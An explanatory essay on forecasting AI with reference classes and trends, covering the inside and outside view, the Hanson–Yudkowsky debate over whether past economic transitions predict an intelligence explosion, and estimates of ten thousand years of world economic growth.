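# Forecasting AI from the history of technology and economic growth

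## Reference classes, trends and knowledge of how AI works

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given abilities, how fast it will get there, and how it will affect the economy and society. Forecasters use two kinds of evidence. Machine-learning evidence is specific to the field, and includes how much computing power goes into training AI systems, how the systems score on tests, and how engineers build them. The other kind covers much more than AI, including thousands of years of world economic growth, the spread of steam, electricity and computers, and how often technologies have improved suddenly. A forecast of AI based on these wider cases or trends is a broad comparison.

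The argument for broad comparisons is based on the psychological finding that people tend to forecast a project badly when they consider only the project itself, and do better when they look at how similar projects turned out. The evidence comes from projects such as writing textbooks and constructing buildings and railways, which have many past cases to compare. Advanced AI has none, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to forecasting its arrival.

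### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the idea in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published as a paper in 1979. They separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about the outcomes of similar cases. For example, an editor judging a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how many copies novels of that type usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mostly on the first kind of knowledge, even when it is scanty.

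Their explanation for late buildings shows why this goes wrong. A building is finished on time only if materials arrive, workers don't strike and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time sees little risk. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A planner who asks how long such buildings usually take gets an estimate that already accounts for such mishaps, without having to imagine them.

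An inside view is based on the particulars of the case, and an outside view is based on the statistics of similar cases, called the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky called these the internal and external approaches. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) used the current name, "inside view", in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, where they blamed it for overly optimistic forecasts.

The best-known example comes from a team Kahneman led in Israel in the 1970s, which was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the guesses ran from eighteen months to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this when writing down an optimistic guess.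 The book took eight more years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the close match with the expert's figures a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far from it.

An outside view is also only a starting point. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining it with knowledge of the case:

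corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* measures how well estimates of this kind have matched outcomes, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If the editor's past estimates had no relation to sales, *r* would be 0 and the corrected estimate would be 4,000. Forecasters can estimate *r* from past predictions if there are any, but otherwise they have to judge it. Much of the disagreement about AI is in effect about *r*, or how far detailed knowledge of AI systems should move a forecast away from the historical average.

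### A tram line judged by other railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that governments use. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps, in which the forecaster picks a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. His data on 172 road projects imply that a road estimated to cost £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance.

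The planners of the Edinburgh tram set their allowance for cost overruns without a reference class of earlier projects. They used the usual method, in which experts list what might go wrong and estimate the likelihood and cost of each item, and a computer simulates the combinations. In the business case of December 2007, they set the allowance at 15% and estimated a 90% chance that it would be enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, compared this with official data on 46 earlier rail projects, which the planners could have consulted. Based on those data, the tram needed an allowance of 40% for a 50% chance of covering the overrun, 57% for an 80% chance and 68% for a 90% chance. The actual overrun was 52%.

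Flyvbjerg had helped compile the rail data, so this verdict on the method doesn't come from a neutral party. The planners had themselves looked at seven light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland and found no overrun above 25%, and a 2005 draft of the business case had put the tram in a category whose data came from three road schemes. Even for a tram, a lot depended on which past projects counted as similar, and that dispute is much harder to settle for AI.

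*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes an attempt to test a reference class. The analysts removed each of 18 road projects in turn and checked whether a budget based on the other 17 would have been large enough. The allowance meant to be enough half the time was enough for 9 of the 18, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14. These results are mostly arithmetic, because in any set of 18 different numbers, exactly nine are below the median of the other 17. A real test needs projects that finish after the reference class is drawn up.

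Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant statistics because the outcomes lie in the distant future. They suggested starting with a broader question. Someone asked in 1977 about England's share of the world market for a new kind of urban transport in 2000 could start from England's share across many advanced technologies, adjust for the trend, and then ask how transport might differ. Broad comparisons for AI work the same way. Flyvbjerg adds two cautions that apply to AI with some force. A suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and an outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

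### Four methods that share a name

In discussions of AI, the term "outside view" has come to mean much more than it did in railway forecasting. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once recommended the outside view warmly but later decided that the phrase was doing more harm than good. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists the methods he remembered people describing as "outside view" or "inside view" in hundreds of conversations. "Outside view" covered reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, deference to the many, distrust of anything that sounds weird, and prior probabilities, including ones from raw intuition. "Inside view" covered detailed models of how AI works, models of any kind, deference to a trusted few, intuitions from imagining the future in detail, subject expertise, and extrapolated trends when people argued for their choice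 of trend.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive was on both lists. Kokotajlo explains that the labels are relative. The model is full of details about AI compared with an extrapolation of world output, but it looks detached and statistical compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

Studies support using reference classes in some settings. He complains that people claim this support for their hunches by calling them outside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. Whatever the true share, forecasters can easily avoid the confusion by saying which method they mean. Four methods matter most for AI.

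A reference class with a dataset, such as the 46 rail projects, has a rule for what belongs in it and enough members to calculate a frequency.

Analogies are held to a lower standard than reference classes, since they may rest on a single case and the likeness may be weak. Kokotajlo's example is someone torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species. Each view suggests a different future, but neither provides a frequency to base a forecast on. After the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, Kokotajlo added a note that people often pass off analogies as reference classes.

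Extrapolating a trend means extending one series of measurements into the future. It doesn't require comparable cases, so it can be used when there are none. It works only if the forces behind the series keep operating, and the series alone can't establish that they will.

A causal model predicts an outcome from its causes. It can handle events with no precedent, as when engineers used physics to land people on the Moon for the first time. But it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, because the calculation still produces an answer when a cause is left out.

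Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought his advice went too far. One agreed that the term "outside view" had made certain arguments about AI seem stronger than they were, but kept using both terms. This reader said that the "outside" list contains ways of looking for patterns, that the "inside" list contains ways of looking for mechanisms, and that it helps to know which kind of argument one is hearing. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the label as evidence that an argument is good. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice "very sensible" but stood by the original.

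A forecaster's choice of method is separate from how broad the evidence is. Evidence from machine learning includes measurements such as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a system), prediction loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It also includes knowledge of how the networks are designed, what data they learn from and how they are trained. A forecaster can extend a line through the benchmark scores, which is trend extrapolation, or reason from the design of the systems to what they will be able to do, which is a causal model. Both methods can also be applied to world economic history.

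### Growth rates and doubling times

The widest comparisons use the growth of the world economy. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year, after inflation. Small differences in this rate have large effects over time, and the doubling time makes them easier to see. At a steady growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

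| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 101 |
| 1% | 70 years | 110 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 10% | 7 years | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). That is growth of about 3.7% a year. Humanity's earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Economists who study AI often use "explosive growth" to mean growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

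Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth the percentage itself rises. A simple version ties the growth rate to the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is output, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on output, so growth is exponential. If *B* is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that needs 100 years for its first doubling needs 50 for the next, then 25, then 12.5. These intervals add up to 200 years in the limit, so the equation implies infinite output by year 200. Since no real economy can produce infinite output, the equation must stop holding before then, but we can't tell from the equation when that happens.

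David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a more complex equation of this family to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE and earlier. He called the exercise "a radically outside view". It is better described as a trend with a causal model behind it than as a reference class like Flyvbjerg's 46 railways, because the equation comes from economic theory and there is only one world economy to fit it to.

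### Three questions about AI

Forecasts of AI may address when AI will reach some ability, such as doing any job that a person can do at a computer, how abruptly it will get there, or how it will affect the economy. People often confuse these three questions, but answering one doesn't settle the others. AI might gain an ability early, and within months rather than decades, while the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, because firms take years to reorganise or because some other step in production limits output.

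Benchmark scores are fairly direct evidence of when AI will gain an ability, but they provide almost no information about how quickly hospitals or builders will change the way they work. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, and that history is a better guide to the speed of adoption, though it doesn't help predict when AI will master a skill. To judge how abruptly AI will improve, forecasters need a step-by-step record of how other technologies improved, with the sudden jumps marked.

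Gross world product (GWP) is the most direct measure for the economic question. It is a poor guide to how abrupt a change is, because the modern series has one figure a year and the ancient estimates are centuries apart. Using it to date human-level AI requires an extra assumption. One argument on Kokotajlo's list is that human-level AI would make GWP grow enormously, so extending the GWP trend to the point of enormous growth gives the date of human-level AI. This works only if AI causes the acceleration and the acceleration follows promptly. If AI matches human abilities but output responds slowly, the trend gives the date when growth accelerates, which is later than the date of human-level AI.

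## The case for broad comparisons and the problem of choosing one

The economist Robin Hanson is the main defender of forecasting AI from the history of economic growth, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has been his most persistent critic. In November 2008 they argued about applying this method to the intelligence explosion, in a long exchange of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself in this way until it overpowered everyone else. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise at less than 1% for an AI that people had programmed by hand, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

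By Hanson's account they agreed on quite a lot. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both thought long-term trends were suggestive of the future "but not strongly so". They disagreed about where a forecaster should get the concepts for thinking about something that has never happened. Hanson's argument, put together from his posts of 2008 and 2013, goes like this:

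1. People who reason through the details of an unfamiliar future make errors that add up, and they trust the result too much.
2. They should rely instead on concepts that have already proved useful on many familiar cases.
3. Economists who study growth have such concepts.
4. In those terms AI resembles the arrival of humans, farming and industry, so forecasters should try those comparisons first.

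Yudkowsky has an objection to each step.

### What the evidence against detailed forecasts covers

The argument starts in Hanson's post *Outside View of Singularity*, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes at length. "Singularity" then commonly meant a sudden speed-up in technology or growth. Hanson complained that nearly everyone writing about a future singularity imagined in detail how it would happen, and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. He preferred to look at earlier speed-ups. He also predicted that people would find excuses for treating the next one as an exception, just as they had once explained why the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

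Yudkowsky replies by looking at what the experiments measured, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. Anyone who knows this can safely ignore a student's plans, because the student is about to do the same thing again under the same pressures. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the next ball from a barrel after watching many others come out. The studies did not test whether past economic transitions are a better guide to AI than reasoning about AI itself.

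He had made the same point earlier in an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and therefore souls survive in the underworld. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato defends this argument by citing Kahneman. Plato says that anyone who objects that death is different from sleep is taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his programmers are better than other people's. His opponent, Phaecrinon, points out that a candle burns down and doesn't light itself again the next day, and asks why life should be compared to sleep and not to a candle. Plato finds it self-evident that life is cyclical. They can't settle the disagreement, because nothing they could observe would show which similarity matters.

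Plato makes some good points too. He says that if people may argue about the reference class, every software manager will claim that his project belongs with those that finished on time. Phaecrinon's only answer to a manager who thinks his project is unlike all others is to call him a fool.

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky sorts forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers who understand every part of a machine can calculate what it will do before it is built. People who face a familiar kind of task, and tend to be too optimistic about it, should go by how such tasks turned out before. Yudkowsky thinks both methods fail for something new with new causes. Forecasters can then only reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions where nearly all the considerations point the same way. They might say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

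He is right that the shopping and homework studies don't extend to forecasting AI. But his alternative, loose reasoning about causes, has even less evidence behind it. In the same post, he tried to think of a historical case where such reasoning had conflicted with an extrapolated trend, to see which did better, but he couldn't.

### Where the concepts come from

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson describes his method as choosing an abstraction, a description that leaves out some details to bring out others, and rejects the view that he was drawing analogies. He gives the example of a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. Someone packing a toolbox cares about its volume and mass, and someone hanging it on a wall cares about its texture and colour. A hammer and a mask might therefore be alike to a decorator but have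 nothing in common to a carpenter. Hanson doesn't mind whether a feature is "deep" or "on the surface", as long as it helps answer the question.

For unfamiliar questions he adds a rule, which he calls testing near and applying far. New concepts are easy to invent, so we should test them on subjects we already know well before applying them to the distant future.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that grouping things together is already a prediction. He complains that Hanson's word "singularity" puts self-improving AI in one group with farming, industry and the human brain, and that anyone who accepts the word has already accepted most of the conclusion. He contrasts two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. We can reason that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die, or that a chemical in hemlock blocks the junctions between nerves and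 muscles, which Socrates has. The second prediction would be possible even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky also noticed that Hanson got all his facts about the hammer by assessing it directly, not by comparing it with other tools.

Hanson answered that his concepts weren't an arbitrary list of past events, because thousands of researchers had spent decades using them to understand systems that grow as their knowledge grows. He argued that a self-improving AI would be such a system.

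Hanson restated the argument five years later in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to power. He denies that any hidden law makes economic transitions alike, and calls their history a "useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate that later evidence can change. He takes three lessons from the arrival of humans, farming and industry: such transitions are very rare, each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and they seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. All three make it less likely that one AI project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson adds that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so it probably wouldn't produce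 a fourth jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

The base rate is a real argument, and Yudkowsky's loose causal reasoning has no equivalent. But using it means treating the redesign of minds as one of dozens of comparable factors that help or hinder growth. Someone who thinks minds are the source of all the other factors wouldn't treat it that way. So the base rate depends on a judgement about how similar the redesign of minds is to those other factors, which is what the two men were arguing about.

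### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's most general objection comes from economics. American data had once shown a trade-off, called the Phillips curve, in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped doing so to push unemployment even lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

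In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general point that a regularity in past data can fail when someone changes the process that produced it. He proposed modeling the underlying factors that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, technology and resource limits. Economists call these models microfoundations.

Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip, which he puts at about every eighteen months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once showed a graph on which a $1,000 computer first matched a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all along the same trend. Yudkowsky asked him why the trend should hold once minds with a billion times as much computing power were working on chips. Kurzweil replied on the spot that those minds were what would keep it going. Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, because engineers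 produce Moore's Law, so faster engineers should make it faster.

Taken literally, the argument leads to the runaway arithmetic of superexponential growth. Suppose computer speed *S* grows exponentially with the time *x* that researchers spend thinking, so that *S* = e^*x* in suitable units. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers, their thinking time passes at the rate *S*:

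d*x*/d*t* = *S*, and so d*S*/d*t* = *S*²

The solution is *S* = 1/(*c* − *t*), which becomes infinite when calendar time *t* reaches the constant *c*. In a simpler version, speed doubles in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and reaches infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, and he expects physical limits to stop any such curve. He concludes only that chips should improve faster once the researchers themselves run on chips.

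He also gives a sceptic's reply. Transistors can be counted, but nobody has measured how "difficult" the next chip is or how much "knowledge" it takes, and some other invented quantity might give a completely different answer. Yudkowsky responds with an extreme case. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he reckons that physics allows minds a million times faster than ours. Such minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of the computing pioneer Alan Turing would take them about 21 hours. He argues that it would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

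That is convincing for the engineers' thinking, but chipmakers also have to build factories and run experiments, which don't speed up just because the engineers think faster. The Lucas critique implies that a pattern may break, but a forecaster needs a further argument to say whether progress will then be faster or slower.

Hanson's comparison is harder to criticize than Kurzweil's graph. Kurzweil extended one curve past a change in its causes, whereas Hanson studies such changes, including the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, so his series already covers several shifts in how growth worked. The critique still applies, because a pattern among transitions also needs a reason to continue. Yudkowsky asked Hanson why the transitions had happened, why they had resembled each other and whether the same causes were still at work. He added that in all of known technological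 history people had never been able to use their gains to get bigger, faster or better-designed brains, which an AI could do. And if better sharing of innovations drove the earlier jumps in growth, as Hanson thinks, those jumps are a good guide to AI only to the extent that AI also works by sharing innovations.

Hanson did describe a mechanism. He imagined an economy of software copies of scanned human brains, which firms could duplicate as cheaply as any program, so that money spent on computers bought skilled workers almost at once. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important improvements. He expected larger or faster minds to add more than extra copies would, and better-designed minds to add the most, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson read a draft and objected that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible, and that every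 model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought these omissions all made Hanson's estimate too low.

When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

### One case, several reference classes

Hanson and Yudkowsky had run into the reference class problem, a difficulty in probability theory that philosophers have discussed since John Venn in the 1860s. Any event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can be more frequent in some than in others. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007). Under this definition, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes that give different probabilities and neither class lies inside the other.

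Their example is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Ten spectators were Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three were Canadian, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (As it happens, these figures settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, there were only ten, and Alfred is the only person who could have been counted twice, so he paid. Real cases seldom come with such a shortcut.)

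Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because a class of people exactly like Alfred contains only Alfred. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions. Suppose two statistical models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they disagree about thousands of them. Researchers can count how many of those patients came back and find that at least one of the models is wrong about that group. This method needs many cases, so it can't pick a class for the arrival of advanced AI, which is a single case.

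People have put AI into at least four classes, with very different results.

| Reference class | What happened before | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | None came true, on one count | No transformation |
| Growth modes | A few sudden and lasting jumps in growth | The economy comes to double every week to a month |
| Big inventions since 1900, such as aircraft and the internet | Growth stayed at a few per cent a year | Growth stays about where it is |
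| New ways of producing complex things | Life began, and later humans began to design | A break larger than anything in economic history |

The count in the first row comes from a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who dismissed the singularity by arguing that such beliefs have a 0% success rate. Hanson proposed the growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. Yudkowsky offered the last row to show how easy it is to come up with such a comparison.

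The way each class is defined also partly determines its answer. People stop calling a belief a prophecy once it has come true, so a list of prophecies will contain mostly failures. Inventions since 1900 leave growth unchanged partly because the starting date excludes the steam engine. Hanson's class consists of events that people chose because growth jumped, so it can show what past jumps were like and how far apart they came, but not whether AI will cause one.

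Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. He also points out that the outcome won't show which class people should have used beforehand. If the economy speeds up everywhere at once, people will say that AI was like farming. If a single AI takes over, they will say it was like the origin of life. If nothing happens, they will compare the predictions about AI to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

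### Rules for choosing a class

Yudkowsky's rule is to distrust a reference class when the new case is less similar to its members than they are to each other. A student's next essay belongs with the last three under this rule, because it differs from them no more than they differ from one another. A tram more or less belongs with earlier railways.

The rule less clearly excludes Hanson's comparison, though Yudkowsky presumably meant it to. Early humans, farms and factories may differ from one another at least as much as AI differs from them. Read literally, the rule is easier to satisfy when the class is more mixed, which can't be right. Yudkowsky's fuller version also requires similar forces to be at work in every case. That excludes the growth modes if, as he thinks, the forces that matter are the speed and design of the minds doing the work. It also excludes his own pairing of the origin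 of life with human design, since blind chemistry and engineering have even less in common. He says he wouldn't extrapolate from the dawn of life and mentions it only to convey how large an event he expects. But the size of the event is one of the main things in dispute, and by his own rule the dawn of life is no evidence about it.

His causal argument also needs some leniency. He observes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and infers that better minds need not become exponentially harder to produce. This applies a lesson about natural selection to programmers. He treats it as one fact among many that a causal model has to fit, which is more modest than using it as a reference class, but someone still has to argue that the lesson holds for programmers.

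Yudkowsky's second test is whether people agree on the class. He thinks that when everyone finds a different class obvious, they are probably trying to extrapolate across too large a gap. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but a strict rule would let anyone veto a comparison by naming another one. Even the planners of a tram and their critics couldn't agree on which projects were similar. Yudkowsky admits that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but he says he has some idea how to check a claim about causes against evidence, and no idea what to do when two people have each picked a class and stopped there. That is a good reason to prefer arguing about causes, but it doesn't show that the conclusions are more accurate. At the end of the dialogue, he has Plato object that two people who argue about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

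Hanson's rule is to use concepts that a substantial community of researchers has found useful on related problems. By that standard, a forecaster may use the ordinary tools of growth economics, such as equations that relate output to labour, capital and technology. The rule gives less support to Hanson's own list of transitions. Economists have tested their tools mostly on economies in which people do the thinking, and there have been only a handful of transitions to test them on. One of the four on his 2008 list is the appearance of animal brains some 600 million years ago, a subject with which economists have little experience. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" as Yudkowsky uses them have been tested even less, and Hanson has asked him to examine how others fared with those concepts.

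In the comments under his 2010 post, Yudkowsky suggested the simpler check of listing the past events as bare facts, without the word that groups them, and seeing how much they still imply. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Yudkowsky rightly thinks that, without the label, these facts sound like weak evidence that an economy run by AI will double within weeks. His own grouping has the same weakness. Its facts are that some molecules began to copy themselves and that, much later, people began to design things, and hardly anything about software follows from these two facts alone.

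Another approach is to work out the causes first and only then decide whether a historical series applies. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blogger who sides with Yudkowsky asks whether dropping a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. Nobody would answer that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes. But we know the series is irrelevant here only because we have already thought about what bombs do, and the blogger could find no rule in Hanson's writing for when the series is relevant. Hanson replied in the comments that the blogger called it arbitrary to estimate rates of change from history but offered no other basis for estimating them. He has a point about rates, since Yudkowsky himself says that his method doesn't produce any.

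## What ten thousand years of economic growth suggest

Hanson's comparison between AI and earlier economic transitions relies on estimates of the size of the world economy since prehistory. People interpret these estimates in three ways. Some think only the last two centuries matter, during which income per person in the leading economies has risen by a little under 2% a year. Hanson sees a sequence of growth modes. Others see one long acceleration, in which the economy has tended to grow faster as it got bigger.

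Forecasts differ widely depending on which pattern growth follows. If growth stays steady, the world economy will expand by perhaps 2.5% a year for the rest of the century. If a new growth mode begins, the economy could double every two weeks. If growth accelerates continuously, the best-known curve reaches infinity in about 2047.

### Estimating ancient output

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate it by multiplying population by average income. This method is more reliable than it may sound, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in output was mostly growth in population. An article from Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, uses human height as a check. Heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age, as one would expect if living standards hardly changed.

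*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates that world output in 10,000 BCE was $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. This assumes 4 million people each producing $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The paper's estimate for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

The population numbers come from a few scholars who worked from ancient censuses and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Their totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but they copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures most of this literature uses, acknowledged that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky". De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) mentions at least one exception to the agreement, an estimate for about 5000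 BCE that is eight times everyone else's. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reviewed six long-run datasets and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work".

Income per person is even harder to estimate. Maddison made estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption probably gets the direction of change wrong for the Black Death. In Roodman's series, average income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, but historians think the Europeans who survived the plague became richer.

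De Long, whose series Hanson used, instead estimated ancient incomes from population growth. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, population grew faster where incomes were higher, by one percentage point for every extra $1,165 of income, and De Long applied that relation to ancient times. Roodman doubts that a relation from the period when people were escaping subsistence holds for the period when they were stuck at it. Maddison's own figures, published later, show income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, whereas De Long's method gives a rise of more than a fifth.

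So a curve drawn through "world output" before 1500 is really a curve drawn through population estimates, with a roughly constant income attached.

### Steady growth

The last two centuries have much better records. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, through a civil war, two world wars and the Depression. Other countries, such as Japan, have grown faster but slowed once they had caught up. The United Nations expects world population growth to fall from about 1% a year now to 0.7% or less by 2100. Roodman combines these facts into the sensible inside view that total growth will be 2.5% a year or less.

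The steady-growth reading has the best data, but the data cover a short period, and the rate can't have held for long before that. If income had grown at 1.7% a year to reach $30,000, it would have been below the $400 subsistence level about 250 years earlier. The data from the steady period alone don't show whether the rate will last.

Economic theory is of limited help here. The standard growth model, for which Robert Solow won a Nobel prize, settles into constant growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Some economists have suggested that population growth is the ultimate source of the steadiness. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person held up. He can't rule out that the steady centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration, or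 the start of a slowdown.

### Hanson's growth modes

The second reading comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He rewrote the paper several times and its figures changed, so the figures below come from his 3 May 2000 revision.

Hanson took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetics, and got 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. He then looked for a few exponential curves that would reproduce them when joined together.

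Hanson first joined the growth curves by adding them together, as if several economies were growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. A slow-growing economy starts out much larger and makes up nearly all of the total until, after a long time, a faster-growing one overtakes it. From then on, the whole economy grows at the faster rate. This is a reasonable model, since farming populations grew for several thousand years before farmers outnumbered hunters. Hanson needed four curves to fit the data this way, and he couldn't say what one of them represented. That curve doubles every 58 years and seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

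His second way lets the old and new economies affect each other. If *x* is the old economy and *y* the new one, the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. When *a* is 1, it is ordinary addition. The switch is sudden when *a* is large, because the total is then close to whichever of the two is bigger, and very gradual when *a* is close to zero. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. That is fairly sudden, which makes sense if hunters and farmers competed for the same land. For the change from farming to industry, *a* is 0.094, which is extremely gradual. Hanson needed only three curves with this form, and he preferred it.

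| Mode | Doubling time, added | Dominant from, added | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

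The top row shows the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record, not economic output. Hanson included it as the process that came before human economies.

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier ones did. In the CES column, the doubling time shrank by a factor of about 150 from brains to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming and 140 from farming to industry. Dividing 6.3 years by each factor gives the paper's three forecasts for the next doubling time, 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

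The precision comes from the choice of functional form. If the curves are simply added, the same procedure gives possible doubling times for the next economy of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, a range from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcement of the work (Hanson, 1998), gave a range from one month to four years, and in the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson expects a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

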